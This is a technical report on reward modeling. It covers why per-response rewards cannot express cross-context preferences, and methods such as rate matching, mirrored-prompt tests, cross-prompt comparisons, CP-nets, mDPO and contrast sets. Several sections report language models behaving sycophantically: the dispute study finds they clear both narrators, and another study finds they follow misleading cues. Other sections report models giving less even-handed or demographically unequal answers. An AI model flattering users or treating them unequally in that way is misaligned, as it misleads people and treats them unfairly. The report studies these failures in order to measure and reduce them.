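Suppose one user asks for an essay in favor of stricter gun laws (prompt x₁), and another asks for an essay against them (x₂). The model can write a full essay (A) or a short outline (B). The developer thinks either is fine as long as both users get the same. If AB means A for the first user and B for the second, the developer prefers AA and BB to AB and BA.

No sum of scores for single responses can represent this preference. Preferring AA to AB requires

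r(x₁,A) + r(x₂,A) > r(x₁,A) + r(x₂,B)

The first term is the same on both sides, so r(x₂,A) must be greater than r(x₂,B). Preferring BB to BA requires

r(x₁,B) + r(x₂,B) > r(x₁,B) + r(x₂,A)

so r(x₂,B) must be greater than r(x₂,A), which is a contradiction.

Knowing the prompt offsets and scales wouldn't help, because the proof covers every possible reward. AA and BB together contain the same four prompt-response pairs as AB and BA together, so the two sets always have the same total reward.

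This case violates separability, or independence, across contexts, which is the assumption that the better response in one context doesn't depend on the responses given in others. The additive representation of preferences between models relies on this assumption. Here, the better response for the second user depends on what the first user got. If both requests came in one conversation, the first answer would be part of the context for the second, and a reward could give a matching answer a higher score. In separate conversations, the context for the second request doesn't include the first answer.

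Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, give the opposite example, in which an agent with two actions must take a different one in each of two states. Any reward that makes both acceptable policies optimal also makes the two unacceptable ones optimal. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove more generally that a set of policies can be the full set of optimal policies for some reward only if each state has a list of acceptable actions and the set includes every combination of them. "Either response, but the same one for both" forbids some combinations, so no reward can make all the acceptable policies optimal and no others.

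Using several rewards together can avoid this problem. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) proves that a multidimensional reward can characterize any set of deterministic policies, apart from degenerate cases. In the essay example, one reward could be 1 for a full essay on x₁, −1 for a full essay on x₂ and 0 for any outline, and a second reward could be the negative of the first. If the developer requires both totals to be at least zero, AA and BB pass while AB and BA fail. But a model that chose at random in each conversation would also pass on average, even though it would treat the two users differently half of the time.

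### Choosing a convention

Training can still produce a consistent model. If the developer decides that everyone gets a full essay, a reward of 1 for A and 0 for B on each prompt makes AA the only optimal policy. Skalse and Abate note that any policy that always gives the same response in the same context is optimal under some reward. Ordinary same-prompt comparisons could then teach the full-essay convention if labelers follow it.

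Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes training of this kind, in which the company rewards Claude for responses closer to a list of written traits. One trait is to answer so that nobody could identify the model as conservative or liberal. A grader can check for this trait one response at a time.

However, a convention doesn't represent the original preference. With the rewards above, AA totals 2, AB and BA total 1, and BB totals 0, so giving both users an outline ranks last. Suppose the model starts by giving everyone an outline, and training teaches it to write full essays only in favor of gun laws. The reward rises from 0 to 1 even though the model now treats the users differently. Skalse and Abate argue that a reward should also rank imperfect policies correctly, since training often doesn't reach the best one.

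Without a convention, labelers who see one prompt at a time and consider both formats acceptable would split about evenly, so the true reward gap between the formats would be zero on each prompt. If a developer estimated the gaps for two prompts separately, random error would make the estimates favor different formats about half the time. A reward model that shares features across prompts might avoid this, but training on these comparisons wouldn't ensure that it does.

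### Target rates

Now suppose a developer wants the doctor in a model's stories to be a woman half of the time. If p is the probability of a woman, the average reward is

p · r(woman) + (1 − p) · r(man)

The average reward is linear in p, so it is highest at p = 0 or p = 1 when the two rewards differ. If they are equal, every value of p is equally good. No choice of rewards therefore makes p = 1/2 the only optimum. Scoring one response at a time can't favor diversity either, because a varied set of good answers can't have a higher average reward than repeating the best one.

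Penalizing divergence from a reference policy makes mixed behavior possible, because the reward gap only shifts the reference policy's odds. If the reference policy makes the doctor a man 90 percent of the time and the penalty weight β is 0.1, a reward advantage of 0.22 for women makes half the doctors women. If the developer later halves β, the same advantage makes 90 percent of them women. So to produce an even split, the reward would have to correct for a particular reference policy and β, even though neither kind of story is better. Labelers who like both equally would produce a gap of zero, which leaves women at 10 percent.

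*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that diversity keeps falling during training without such a penalty. The penalty preserves some diversity but lowers accuracy on the training problems.

In *MaD-RL*, Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues (2026) started with a model that solved math problems in five languages in roughly equal proportions, then trained it with a reward only for correctness. After training, it answered mostly in Chinese on one set of problems and mostly in Spanish on another. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that no metric that scores one output at a time can detect this kind of collapse, because each output is good by the measured standard. Adding a bonus for unpredictable output can spread the answers across languages again, but it doesn't set the proportion in each language.

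Kulkarni and colleagues instead make the reward depend on how common each language currently is:

reward for a response in language z = target share of z − current share of z

Suppose the target is 20 percent for each of five languages, and 8 of 16 sampled solutions are in Chinese and 2 are in Hindi. Each Chinese solution gets −0.3 and each Hindi one gets 0.075, in addition to a reward for correctness. The same Chinese solution could get a positive reward in a sample with less Chinese. Kulkarni and colleagues prove that, with exact shares, this reward reduces the squared distance between the actual and target proportions. It can't directly encourage a language that is missing from the sample, so the researchers first fine-tuned the model to use all five.

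### Matching a rate across prompts

Sometimes the right rate is unknown, but it should be the same on two prompts. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, used multiple-choice questions with and without a cue that pointed to a wrong answer. Let p be the share of sampled responses that choose the wrong answer with the cue, and p₀ the share without it. Let T be 1 if a particular response chooses that answer and 0 otherwise. A response to the version with the cue gets the reward

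−(p − p₀)(T − p)

If the rates are 40 and 5 percent, a response that follows the cue gets a reward of −0.21 and one that doesn't gets 0.14. Once the rates match, both get zero. Imran and colleagues note that this departs from the standard algorithm's assumption that each reward depends only on its own response.

Two models trained on 64 questions, with 128 responses to each version of a question, also became less likely to follow other types of cues. An earlier method, which trains a model to copy the answers it gives without the cue, did this for only one of the two models and used 2,048 examples.

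A model can treat two contexts differently even when its average rates are equal. For example, if a cue moves the model toward the suggested answer on half of the questions and away from it on the other half, the model gives that answer equally often with and without the cue, but every answer has changed. An evaluation therefore has to compare the responses to each question with and without the cue.

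### Mirrored political requests

Anthropic's test of political even-handedness compares the responses to paired prompts, using 1,350 pairs on 150 topics. The prompts in each pair are similar requests from opposing political perspectives, such as essays arguing for the Democratic and Republican approaches to healthcare. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two responses had similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would get a low score, although a grader who saw only the bullet points might find them acceptable.

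The test also measured refusals and how often responses acknowledged opposing views, both of which a grader can see in a single response:

| Model | Even-handedness | Acknowledged opposing views | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | Near 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% | 3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% | 9% |

Llama 4 acknowledged opposing views almost as often as Grok 4 and Sonnet 4.5 but was much less even-handed. Its refusals don't seem to explain the whole difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 percent on even-handedness and GPT-5 scored 89 percent.

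The developer of two of the models designed the test, and one of those models did the grading. GPT-5 agreed with that model's even-handedness grades 92 percent of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed 85 percent of the time. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the two graders differed most on Llama 4, partly because GPT-5 sometimes accepted a response that seemed helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user asked. The models were also set up differently, with only some receiving a system prompt, and the topics were mainly American.

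### Both sides of a dispute

A model that tells a user they did nothing wrong may be flattering them or applying lenient moral standards. In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) separate these explanations by presenting the same conflict from both sides. They took 1,591 Reddit posts in which people asked whether they had behaved badly and readers sided with them. GPT-4o rewrote each story from the other person's point of view, and the tested model then judged whether the narrator of each version was at fault. A model with consistent standards should blame the same person both times.

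The score is the share of conflicts in which the model clears both narrators. Suppose two models each clear half of the original narrators and half of the opposing ones. One clears exactly one narrator in every conflict, so it scores 0 percent. The other clears both narrators in half of the conflicts and blames both in the rest, so it scores 50 percent, even though the two models have identical rates on single responses.

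On average, the 11 models in the study cleared both narrators in 48 percent of conflicts. The rate was 15 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, 22 percent for GPT-5 and 68 percent for Llama 3 8B.

Cheng and colleagues also found a possible cause in preference data. In three public datasets, 38 percent of the preferred responses to advice queries validated the user's feelings or perspective, compared with 33 percent of the rejected ones. Labelers see only the user's side, so they can reward support for each narrator without noticing the contradiction. Cheng and colleagues reduced the problem by using direct preference optimization to train a model to favor responsibility. That model cleared both narrators in 23 percent of conflicts, although it could answer only yes or no.

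The rewritten stories are a weakness of the test. Wang's *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* found that 52 percent of them had lost important details. With only the faithful ones included, the measured rate fell by 13 percentage points but remained substantial.

The result also depends on how people reach the model. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) repeated the test on newer models with 1,000 pairs of stories. DeepSeek-V4-Flash cleared both narrators in 82 percent of conflicts through its API but 43 percent in its consumer app. For ChatGPT-5.3, the rate was 24 percentage points higher in the app.

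### Changing the user's identity

If a model gives a woman a simplified, reassuring answer and a man a more technical answer to the same question, the problem may be visible only when the two answers are compared. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* tests for this with about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in race or gender. Each pair has a label for whether the difference should affect the answer, since some requests do depend on race or gender.

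The experiment compared five versions of a 4-billion-parameter model, all trained on pairs of prompts where identity should not matter. One was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning and the other four with methods that link the two prompts in a pair. All five earned similar average rewards on separate prompts that didn't mention demographics. But the ordinary version had the largest demographic gap in yes-or-no decisions, and language-model judges gave it the lowest ratings for keeping its advice, tone and assumptions about the user's abilities consistent.

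One of the linked methods penalizes the squared difference between the average rewards on the two prompts. The prompt offset affects this penalty, because the averages can differ even if the model treats both users identically. A revised method rewrites the responses to the man's prompt so that they refer to a woman, then scores both sets under the woman's prompt. It also does the reverse, scoring both sets under the man's prompt. The offset cancels because each comparison uses a single prompt. The judges rated this version best. All four methods slowed the growth of unequal treatment during training, but none prevented it.

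Identity tests also need a baseline, because any change in wording can alter a model's answer. *Compared to What?* (2026) found that harmless paraphrases of patient descriptions changed a model's answers almost as often as swapping the patient's gender did. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026) tests for gender bias in emergency triage with 9,346 pairs of patient descriptions. One of its changes could serve as a baseline. This change replaces the patient's name with another typical of the same gender and race, such as Aaliyah for Keisha, and keeps the clinical details the same.

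## What do comparisons across contexts add?

In a cross-context comparison, a labeler compares things from different contexts, such as an answer for a nurse and an answer for a child. These judgments can determine the prompt offset or the prompt scale, depending on what the labeler is asked. For example, suppose labelers judge by the rewards in the painkiller example and their choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. The detailed answer D has a reward of 3 in the hospital tool (H) and 0 in the homework app (K), while the brief answer C has a reward of 1 in both.

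### One response in two contexts

A labeler can look at D in both contexts and say where it is the better answer. The choice depends on

r(H,D) − r(K,D)

= [a(H) − a(K)] + [c(H,D) − c(K,D)]

= 1.5 + 1.5 = 3

The response effect cancels, leaving the offsets and the interactions. Labelers pick the hospital 95 percent of the time, perhaps because detail suits nurses or because any answer gets a higher reward there. If we add 10 to both rewards in the app, labelers will almost always pick the app, even though D is still the worse answer for a child.

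Also comparing C across the contexts separates the two explanations. C's gap between the contexts is 1.5 − 1.5 = 0. The results for D and C differ by 3, the same difference of gaps that shows an interaction in same-prompt data. The average of the two results, 1.5, is the difference between the prompt offsets.

However, these judgments don't show which response is better in either context. D could beat C by 2 in the hospital and lose by 1 in the app, or win by 12 in the hospital and 9 in the app. Measuring the gap between C and D on just one of the two prompts would settle this.

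### Two different prompt-response pairs

A labeler can also compare D in the hospital with C in the app. The reward gap is 3 − 1 = 2, so labelers prefer D in the hospital 88 percent of the time. This comparison connects two components of the comparison graph that same-prompt comparisons leave separate. Together with the same-prompt gaps of 2 and −1, it determines all four rewards up to one shared constant. It would also reveal the shift of 10 in the app, which would make labelers prefer D in the hospital less than once in a thousand times.

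If same-prompt comparisons connect the responses to each of n prompts, n − 1 well-placed links between prompts are enough to connect everything. For InstructGPT, that would be about 33,000 links. But errors add up along a chain of links. With 100 judgments per link and gaps of about 2, the standard error is 0.31 for each link and 3.1 for a chain of 100. Comparing every prompt with the same reference answer would put any two prompts two links apart, for a standard error of 0.44.

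These comparisons can also reveal the prompt scale when labelers' noise varies by prompt, as long as the noise is the same in all cross-context judgments. Comparing both hospital answers with C in the app gives gaps of 2 and 0, so the hospital answers are 2 apart. Comparing D in the hospital with both app answers gives gaps of 3 and 2, so the app answers are 1 apart in the same unit.

If labelers never err, their choices give only a ranking of all the prompt-response pairs. That ranking sometimes shows which context has the larger reward gap. For example, if a third context had rewards of 2.5 and 1.5, both would fall between the hospital's 3 and 1, so the hospital gap must be larger. The painkiller rewards don't overlap in this way.

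### Two improvements or two models

Suppose a labeler decides whether it matters more to give the nurse D instead of C or to give the child C instead of D. The choice depends on

[r(H,D) − r(H,C)] − [r(K,C) − r(K,D)] = 2 − 1 = 1

Both offsets cancel because each bracket contains only one context, so the answer gives information about the prompt scale but not the offset. A labeler who never errs reveals only which improvement is larger. To find the ratio of the two improvements, the developer could ask whether improving the answer given to one nurse matters more than improving the answers given to n children. If the labeler switches at n = 2, the hospital gap is twice as large as the gap for one child. This serves the same purpose as asking what people would pay for each improvement, but it assumes that benefits to different people can be added together.

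When labelers compare two whole models, π₁ and π₂, the difference in value is

Σₓ p(x) Σ_y [π₁(y|x) − π₂(y|x)] r(x,y)

The offsets cancel here too. If the hospital and the app are equally common, a model that always gives D beats one that always gives C by 0.5 on average. This average combines every context in which the models differ, so a developer who wants to know about particular contexts needs to compare models that differ in only a few.

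Labelers who see how each model behaves in many contexts can also express preferences about consistency. For example, they can prefer a model that treats mirrored political requests alike.

Each vote on a chatbot leaderboard compares two responses to one prompt, not two whole models, so a vote about a spelling error counts as much as one about a dangerous dose. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) describes a leaderboard that ranked 130 models from more than 1.7 million such votes.

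### Absolute ratings

A labeler can also rate each answer separately on a fixed scale. If labelers use the scale the same way in every context, their average ratings determine the offsets and the relative sizes of the gaps. The rating experiments in *Poolwise* relied on this kind of information.

| Question for the labeler | Quantity judged | What cancels | What the answers can determine |
|---|---|---|---|
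| Is D or C better in H? | r(H,D) − r(H,C) = 2 | Prompt offset | The better response in that context |
| Is D better in H or in K? | r(H,D) − r(K,D) = 3 | Response effect | Offset and interaction mixed together, unless labelers also judge a second response |
| Is D in H better than C in K? | r(H,D) − r(K,C) = 2 | Only a constant common to all rewards | Difference in offsets, if the same-prompt gaps are known |
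| Which improvement matters more? | 2 − 1 = 1 | Both offsets | Prompt scale |
| Is a model that always gives D better than one that always gives C? | 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 | All offsets | Prompt scale, weighted by how common each context is |
| How good is D in H? | r(H,D) = 3 | Nothing | Offset and scale, if labelers use ratings consistently |

### What does "better" mean when the prompts differ?

The table assumes that labelers mean the same thing by "better" in every question. Suppose a labeler compares an excellent poem about snow with a mediocre reply to someone who has taken too many painkillers. The poem is the better answer to its question, but the mediocre reply may have done more good. If the labeler instead considers how things turned out overall, they may prefer the poem again, because nobody in that conversation has taken an overdose.

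The painkiller example shows how much the interpretation matters. Suppose a flat refusal is worth 0 in the hospital and −1 in the app. Labelers could judge the value of each outcome, how close each answer comes to the best one for its question, or how much better it is than a refusal:

| What labelers judge | D in H | C in H | D in K | C in K | Prefer D in H to C in K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the outcome | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 88% |
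| Closeness to the best answer | 0 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 50% |
| Improvement over a refusal | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 73% |

Every row has a gap of 2 between D and C in the hospital and −1 in the app, so same-prompt comparisons can't show which interpretation labelers use. Cross-context comparisons would give a different offset for each interpretation. If half the labelers judged the value of the outcome and half judged closeness to the best answer, 69 percent would prefer D in the hospital. A reward model would then learn a gap of 0.80, which is wrong under both interpretations.

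The right interpretation depends on how the developer will use the scores. A developer training an assistant to plan a conversation needs scores that measure the value of the outcome, because the assistant's replies affect which context comes next. A developer selecting examples of good writing from many prompts may prefer scores that measure closeness to the best answer.

Labelers may also make allowances for difficulty, such as giving a partial proof of a hard theorem the same rating as a correct sum, which changes the offset. If they go further and give the best answer to every question a 10 and the worst a 0, their ratings contain no information about the prompt scale.

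### Preferences with all else equal

Artificial intelligence researchers worked out much of the theory of such questions between 2001 and 2007, in papers that went online some years later. Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2011), in *CP-nets*, wanted a way to record preferences that ordinary people could state easily. In a conditional preference network, or CP-net, a person describes an outcome by its attributes. For each attribute, the person names its parents, which are the other attributes that affect the preference over its values, and ranks those values for every combination of the parents' values. Each ranking applies with all else equal, so it compares only outcomes that agree on every other attribute.

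One of their examples is a dinner. The diner prefers fish soup to vegetable soup, white wine with fish soup, and red wine with vegetable soup. If we think of the soup as the context and the wine as the response, the two statements about wine are same-context comparisons. The statement about soup compares contexts with the response held fixed, and it applies to both wines. Together they rank all four dinners:

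fish and white > fish and red > vegetable and red > vegetable and white

The step from fish soup with red wine to vegetable soup with red wine comes from the statement about soup. Without that statement, we would know the right wine for each soup but not how dinners with different soups compare.

The diner finds the best dinner by choosing the best soup and then the best wine for it. Boutilier and colleagues prove that this procedure finds the best outcome for any CP-net without cyclic dependencies. If the soup is already fixed, the statements about wine are enough to choose the wine, just as same-prompt comparisons are enough for an assistant that can give its best response in every context.

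But CP-nets often can't resolve a trade-off. Suppose the two attributes are a model's answer in the hospital and its answer in the app. If we know only that D is preferred in the hospital and C in the app, all else equal, we can't tell whether it is better for the model to be right only in the hospital or only in the app.

### Local and global questions

Boutilier, Bacchus and Brafman (2013), in *UCP-Networks*, added numbers to CP-nets. In one version, they rescale the values in each context so that the worst option scores 0 and the best scores 1. Each context then has a multiplicative weight and an additive weight. In this report's notation, with v for the rescaled value:

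r(x,y) = (multiplicative weight of x) · v(x,y) + (additive weight of x)

The multiplicative weight corresponds to the prompt scale and the additive weight to the prompt offset. With the flat refusal included, the painkiller rewards become:

| Context | v for D | v for C | v for a refusal | Multiplicative weight | Additive weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| K | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | −1 |

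People can supply the values of v by answering questions about one context at a time. In the hospital, a labeler could choose between C for certain and a gamble that gives D with probability p and a refusal otherwise. If the labeler is indifferent at p = 1/3, v for C is 1/3. Such answers give no information about either weight.

The additive weight matters at a dinner because the diner also chooses the soup, but not for an assistant that can't influence who asks the question.

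The developer may not need exact weights. Suppose an assistant can't read the system prompt and must give either D or C in both contexts. D's advantage over C, added up over the two contexts, is

(2/3) · (weight of H) − (1/2) · (weight of K)

where both weights are multiplicative. If all we know is that each weight lies between 1 and 4, choosing D could cost up to 1.33 compared with the better choice, while choosing C could cost up to 2.17. Boutilier and colleagues call this largest possible loss the maximum regret and recommend the option that minimizes it, which here is D. If a labeler then says that the weight of H is at least as large as that of K, D must be the better choice, and no more questions are needed.

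Braziunas and Boutilier (2012), in *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models*, studied a broader class of utilities, which are sums of parts that may share attributes. For a three-course dinner, the total could be

u(wine, soup, dessert) = u₁(wine, soup) + u₂(soup, dessert)

The numbers in each part have no meaning on their own. Suppose u₁ is 10 for a certain wine with fish soup and 5 for the same wine with vegetable soup. We can subtract 5 from u₁ for every dinner with fish soup, add 5 to it for every dinner with vegetable soup, and make the opposite changes to u₂. Now u₁ is 5 with fish soup and 10 with vegetable soup, but the total for every dinner is unchanged. Braziunas and Boutilier describe this as utility flowing from one part to another.

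They solve this by holding the neighboring attributes at default values and using local questions, which concern only a few attributes, to find the relative values within each part. They then use global questions about complete outcomes to put the parts on a common scale. Each part needs at most two global questions, one with that part at its best and one with it at its worst, both with everything else at the default.

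For a language model, a complete outcome is the model's behavior in every context. If each of InstructGPT's 33,000 prompts were a separate part, a developer would need up to 66,000 comparisons of whole models. In practice, the developer would have to assume that similar prompts have similar scales.

Braziunas and Boutilier tested how far local questions can reduce regret in *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2012). Simulated users rented cars described by 26 attributes, with about 61 billion possible combinations. Most strategies that used only local questions reduced the maximum regret from 0.30 to 0.05 in fewer than 40 questions. The program started with bounds on the utilities of the complete outcomes, so it already had some information about the common scale. Only strategies that included global questions reduced the regret to zero.

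The weakest strategy used only local comparisons, in which the user says which of two partial outcomes is better. These are the closest equivalent of same-prompt preference data. They worked well for about the first ten questions but were then less effective than questions involving gambles, which reveal how much better one outcome is than another. The authors expected people to find comparisons easier than gambles and local questions easier than global ones, but didn't test this on people.

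### Comparing responses to different prompts

Sun and colleagues brought cross-context comparisons to language-model training in 2024. They noted that the Bradley-Terry model does not require both responses to answer the same prompt, and argued that comparing responses to different prompts would make labels more accurate.

Sun and colleagues argue that larger reward gaps are easier to judge. Suppose the rewards of responses to one prompt are normally distributed with a variance of 1, and labelers choose according to the Bradley-Terry model. Labelers then pick the better of two random responses 67.5 percent of the time. If the average rewards of different prompts also have a variance of 1, the gaps between responses to different prompts tend to be larger, and labelers pick the better one 72.5 percent of the time. Sun and colleagues also prove that, for a broad class of distributions, mixing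 prompts never lowers average accuracy.

A more accurate label isn't always more useful, though, because part of the larger gap comes from differences between the prompts, and those differences don't help in choosing among responses to one prompt.

To test the idea, they generated responses to prompts from the two halves of HH-RLHF using three language models, each before and after fine-tuning. A published reward model scored the responses in place of human labelers, and the researchers added random errors that were more common when two scores were close. They then trained small reward models on 40,000 comparisons, either between responses to the same prompt or between randomly chosen prompt-response pairs. For each new prompt, each trained model picked the best of 500 responses, and the published model scored the pick.

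The models trained on cross-prompt comparisons generally picked better responses. Learning the prompt offsets can't explain this, because the offset is the same for all 500 responses. A more likely explanation is that the larger gaps gave the models clearer evidence about features that matter for many prompts.

A further experiment supports this explanation. Sun and colleagues generated ten responses to each prompt and built same-prompt pairs from either the two middle-ranked responses or the best and the worst. Training on the middle-ranked pairs often failed to produce a useful reward model, and mixing prompts helped a great deal. With the best and worst responses, mixing prompts lost most of its advantage but did no obvious harm. Randomly chosen same-prompt pairs differed in quality about as little as the middle-ranked pairs, so ordinary datasets may benefit from mixing.

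The experiment avoided the hardest part of cross-context labeling, deciding what "better" means. The published reward model could score any response to any prompt, and the researchers assumed that errors depended only on the gap between scores. People may find it harder to compare a poem with medical advice than to compare two poems. And if the published model learned from same-prompt comparisons, as many reward models do, its training didn't constrain how it compared responses to different prompts.

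In a follow-up, *Reviving The Classics*, Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) used Fisher information to choose which pairs to label. A comparison is useful when the responses have very different features but the outcome is uncertain. They point out that a chess match between a world champion and a beginner reveals little about either player. One of their best-performing methods selects comparisons to maximize the determinant of the information matrix. They also report that allowing cross-prompt comparisons made labeling significantly more efficient.

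That determinant also increases when comparisons give information about the prompt offset. In the painkiller example, the information matrix for same-prompt comparisons has a determinant of zero, because they give no information about the weight of k, the feature that marks the app. Adding one comparison of D in both contexts makes the determinant positive. A developer who only needs to choose among responses to the same prompt may therefore spend some of the labeling budget on an offset that doesn't affect the choice.

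### One response with two images

Work on models that answer questions about images led to cross-context comparisons for a different reason. In *MDPO*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train a 3-billion-parameter model on 10,000 comparisons, then repeated the training with all the images removed. The model trained without images did about as well, or slightly better, on a test of hallucination, meaning describing things that aren't in the image. So the model trained with images had apparently learned little from them during DPO, even though they were part of the context.

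Their method, mDPO, adds comparisons in which only the image changes. The preferred side has the original image and a good response. The rejected side has the same response with a randomly cropped version of the image. If m₊ is the original image, m₋ the cropped one, q the question and y the response, the extra loss is

−log σ(β log[π(y|m₊,q)/π₀(y|m₊,q)] − β log[π(y|m₋,q)/π₀(y|m₋,q)])

A model that ignores the image can't reduce this loss, because both terms would be the same. mDPO also adds an anchor, a loss that discourages the model from making the preferred response less likely than it was under the reference model.

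| Model and training | Quality score, 0 to 6 | Responses with hallucinations | Image descriptions with hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bunny, 3 billion, before preference training | 2.11 | 58% | 43.0% |
| Bunny, DPO | 2.28 | 56% | 44.3% |
| Bunny, mDPO | 2.96 | 42% | 27.0% |
| LLaVA, 7 billion, before preference training | 2.19 | 57% | 54.7% |
| LLaVA, DPO | 2.14 | 65% | 49.0% |
| LLaVA, mDPO | 2.39 | 54% | 35.7% |

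The middle two columns come from the benchmark MMHalBench and the last from Object HalBench. Human experts also judged the 3-billion-parameter model's answers after mDPO to be as good as or better than those after DPO in 89 percent of cases. On another benchmark, however, the same model's descriptions covered 67 percent of the objects in an image after mDPO, compared with 74 percent after DPO, so some of the improvement may come from mentioning fewer objects.

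*MCM-DPO* (Fu, Huang et al., 2025) extended the idea to alt-text, the short descriptions that tell blind users what an image shows. A good description also depends on the social media post that accompanies the image. The method combines ordinary response comparisons with six other kinds, in which the image, the post or both change, sometimes together with the response. It outperformed DPO and supervised fine-tuning on images from Twitter and Pinterest.

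Changing the response and the image together has a drawback. If m and m′ are two images, the reward gap is

r(m,y₊) − r(m′,y₋) = [r(m,y₊) − r(m,y₋)] + [r(m,y₋) − r(m′,y₋)]

The left-hand bracket is an ordinary same-prompt gap. If that gap is large, a model can fit the comparison without using the image. Comparisons that change only the image don't allow this shortcut.

### The term that doesn't cancel

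All these methods adapt DPO, whose formula for the reward includes the normalizing term β log Z(x). It cancels within one prompt, but in a comparison across contexts, the reward gap contains the extra term

β log Z(x) − β log Z(x′)

mDPO leaves this term out.

In the painkiller example, suppose β = 1 and the reference model gives D and C equally often. Under the optimal policy, D's implicit reward is then 0.57 in the hospital and −0.62 in the app, a gap of 1.19. This understates the true gap of 3 by 1.81, which is log Z(H) − log Z(K).

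If training leaves out the Z terms, the comparison of D in the two contexts will keep changing the policy until the implicit gap reaches 3. D would then have to be 20 times as likely in the hospital as in the app. If it stayed at the optimal 88 percent in the hospital, it would fall to 4 percent in the app, where the optimum is 27 percent. Labelers consider C equally good in both contexts, so training on comparisons of C would push it toward being equally likely in both, although the optimal policy gives it 12 percent of the time in the hospital and 73 percent in the app.

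The prompt offset makes this worse. Adding 10 to both rewards in the app doesn't change the optimal policy, but labelers would say that D is better in the app than in the hospital. Without the Z terms, training on that judgment would make D more likely in the app. A separate reward model avoids the problem because it outputs the reward itself and can learn any offset.

In *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) identified the term missing from mDPO and similar methods. They show that omitting it changes how strongly each comparison affects the model. In our example, when the policy is already optimal, a judgment that D is better in the hospital should push with strength 0.05. Without the Z terms, the strength is 0.23, about five times as large.

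Their method, SymMPO, pairs each image m with a similar image m′ and obtains a good response to the same question for each, y for m and y′ for m′. The model then learns from two comparisons, y over y′ with image m and y′ over y with image m′. Each comparison contains only one image, so Z cancels and doesn't need to be estimated. In the painkiller example, this would mean preferring D to C in the hospital and C to D in the app. SymMPO therefore avoids the Z problem by returning to same-prompt comparisons, which can reveal an interaction but not the prompt offset.

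SymMPO also penalizes the squared difference between the two reward gaps, on the grounds that nearly identical images should produce similar gaps. This amounts to an assumption about the prompt scale. In the painkiller example, the gaps in favor of the better answer are 2 and 1, so the penalty would push them closer together even though they should differ. Liu and colleagues gave the penalty a very small weight.

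They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with each method on data from the same 21,400 image-question pairs:

| Measure | DPO | mDPO | SymMPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| HallusionBench, accuracy | 40.2% | 42.8% | 44.3% |
| AMBER, accuracy | 71.3% | 80.6% | 82.6% |
| MMHal-Bench, quality score | 2.44 | 2.71 | 2.89 |
| MMHal-Bench, responses with hallucinations | 49.0% | 50.0% | 42.7% |
| Object-HalBench, responses with hallucinations | 12.9% | 19.9% | 19.5% |

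SymMPO did better than mDPO on every measure, but plain DPO had the fewest hallucinations on Object-HalBench, which tests detailed descriptions. Liu and colleagues suggest that their automatically generated training responses were unreliable about fine visual details.

These results don't show how much the missing Z terms matter in practice. SymMPO also learns from a second good response for each similar image and penalizes unequal gaps. MMHal-Bench has only 96 images, so the difference between 50.0 and 42.7 percent is seven responses. Removing the paired comparisons from SymMPO raised its hallucination rate on this benchmark back to 50.0 percent, but removing the anchor, which mDPO also has, raised it to 59.4 percent.

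## How can same-prompt data be designed to reveal context-dependence?

Comparisons across contexts require labelers to decide what "better" means when the prompts differ. A developer who only needs to know how the best response varies with context can avoid this by collecting same-prompt comparisons of the same two responses in several contexts. The difficulty is choosing the contexts, and researchers who build text classifiers have worked on a similar problem since about 2019.

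### Contrast sets

A classifier can score well for the wrong reasons if its training and test data have the same gaps. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) proposed a stricter test. An expert takes a test example and makes small edits that usually change the correct answer. The original and its edited versions form a contrast set. For example, a model might have to judge whether a sentence about two dogs describes a pair of photographs. Changing "dogs" to "cats" makes the sentence false but leaves nearly everything else the same. A model is consistent on a contrast set only if it gets every version right.

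Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten datasets, including these:

| Task | Original examples | Edited examples | Whole sets correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a movie review positive? | 93.8% | 84.2% | 77.8% |
| Answer a yes-or-no question about a passage | 86.1% | 71.1% | 59.0% |
| Does a sentence describe two images? | 76.4% | 61.1% | 30.1% |
| Which word does a phrase modify? | 64.7% | 46.0% | 17.3% |

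The edited examples weren't much harder for people, whose scores fell by 0.4 to 6.8 percentage points on the four datasets where the researchers tested this. In the last task, the final phrase of "They demanded talks with local US commanders" modifies "talks", but if the phrase were "with great urgency", it would modify "demanded". The model usually chose the same word whichever phrase followed, much as a reward model can score the same response higher whatever the prompt.

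A contrast set can reveal a failure but can't prove that a model is right, because nobody can write every possible edit.

### Training on edited examples

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, used edits for training. They paid crowd workers to reverse the sentiment of movie reviews without making unnecessary changes, for example by changing "3 stars out of 10" to "8 stars out of 10". A small neural network trained on 1,707 original reviews correctly classified 79.3 percent of original test reviews but only 55.7 percent of edited ones. After training on both original and edited reviews, it correctly classified 81.7 percent of the originals and 92.0 percent of the edited ones. A film's genre stopped predicting the sentiment, because each review now had a near copy about the same film with the opposite label.

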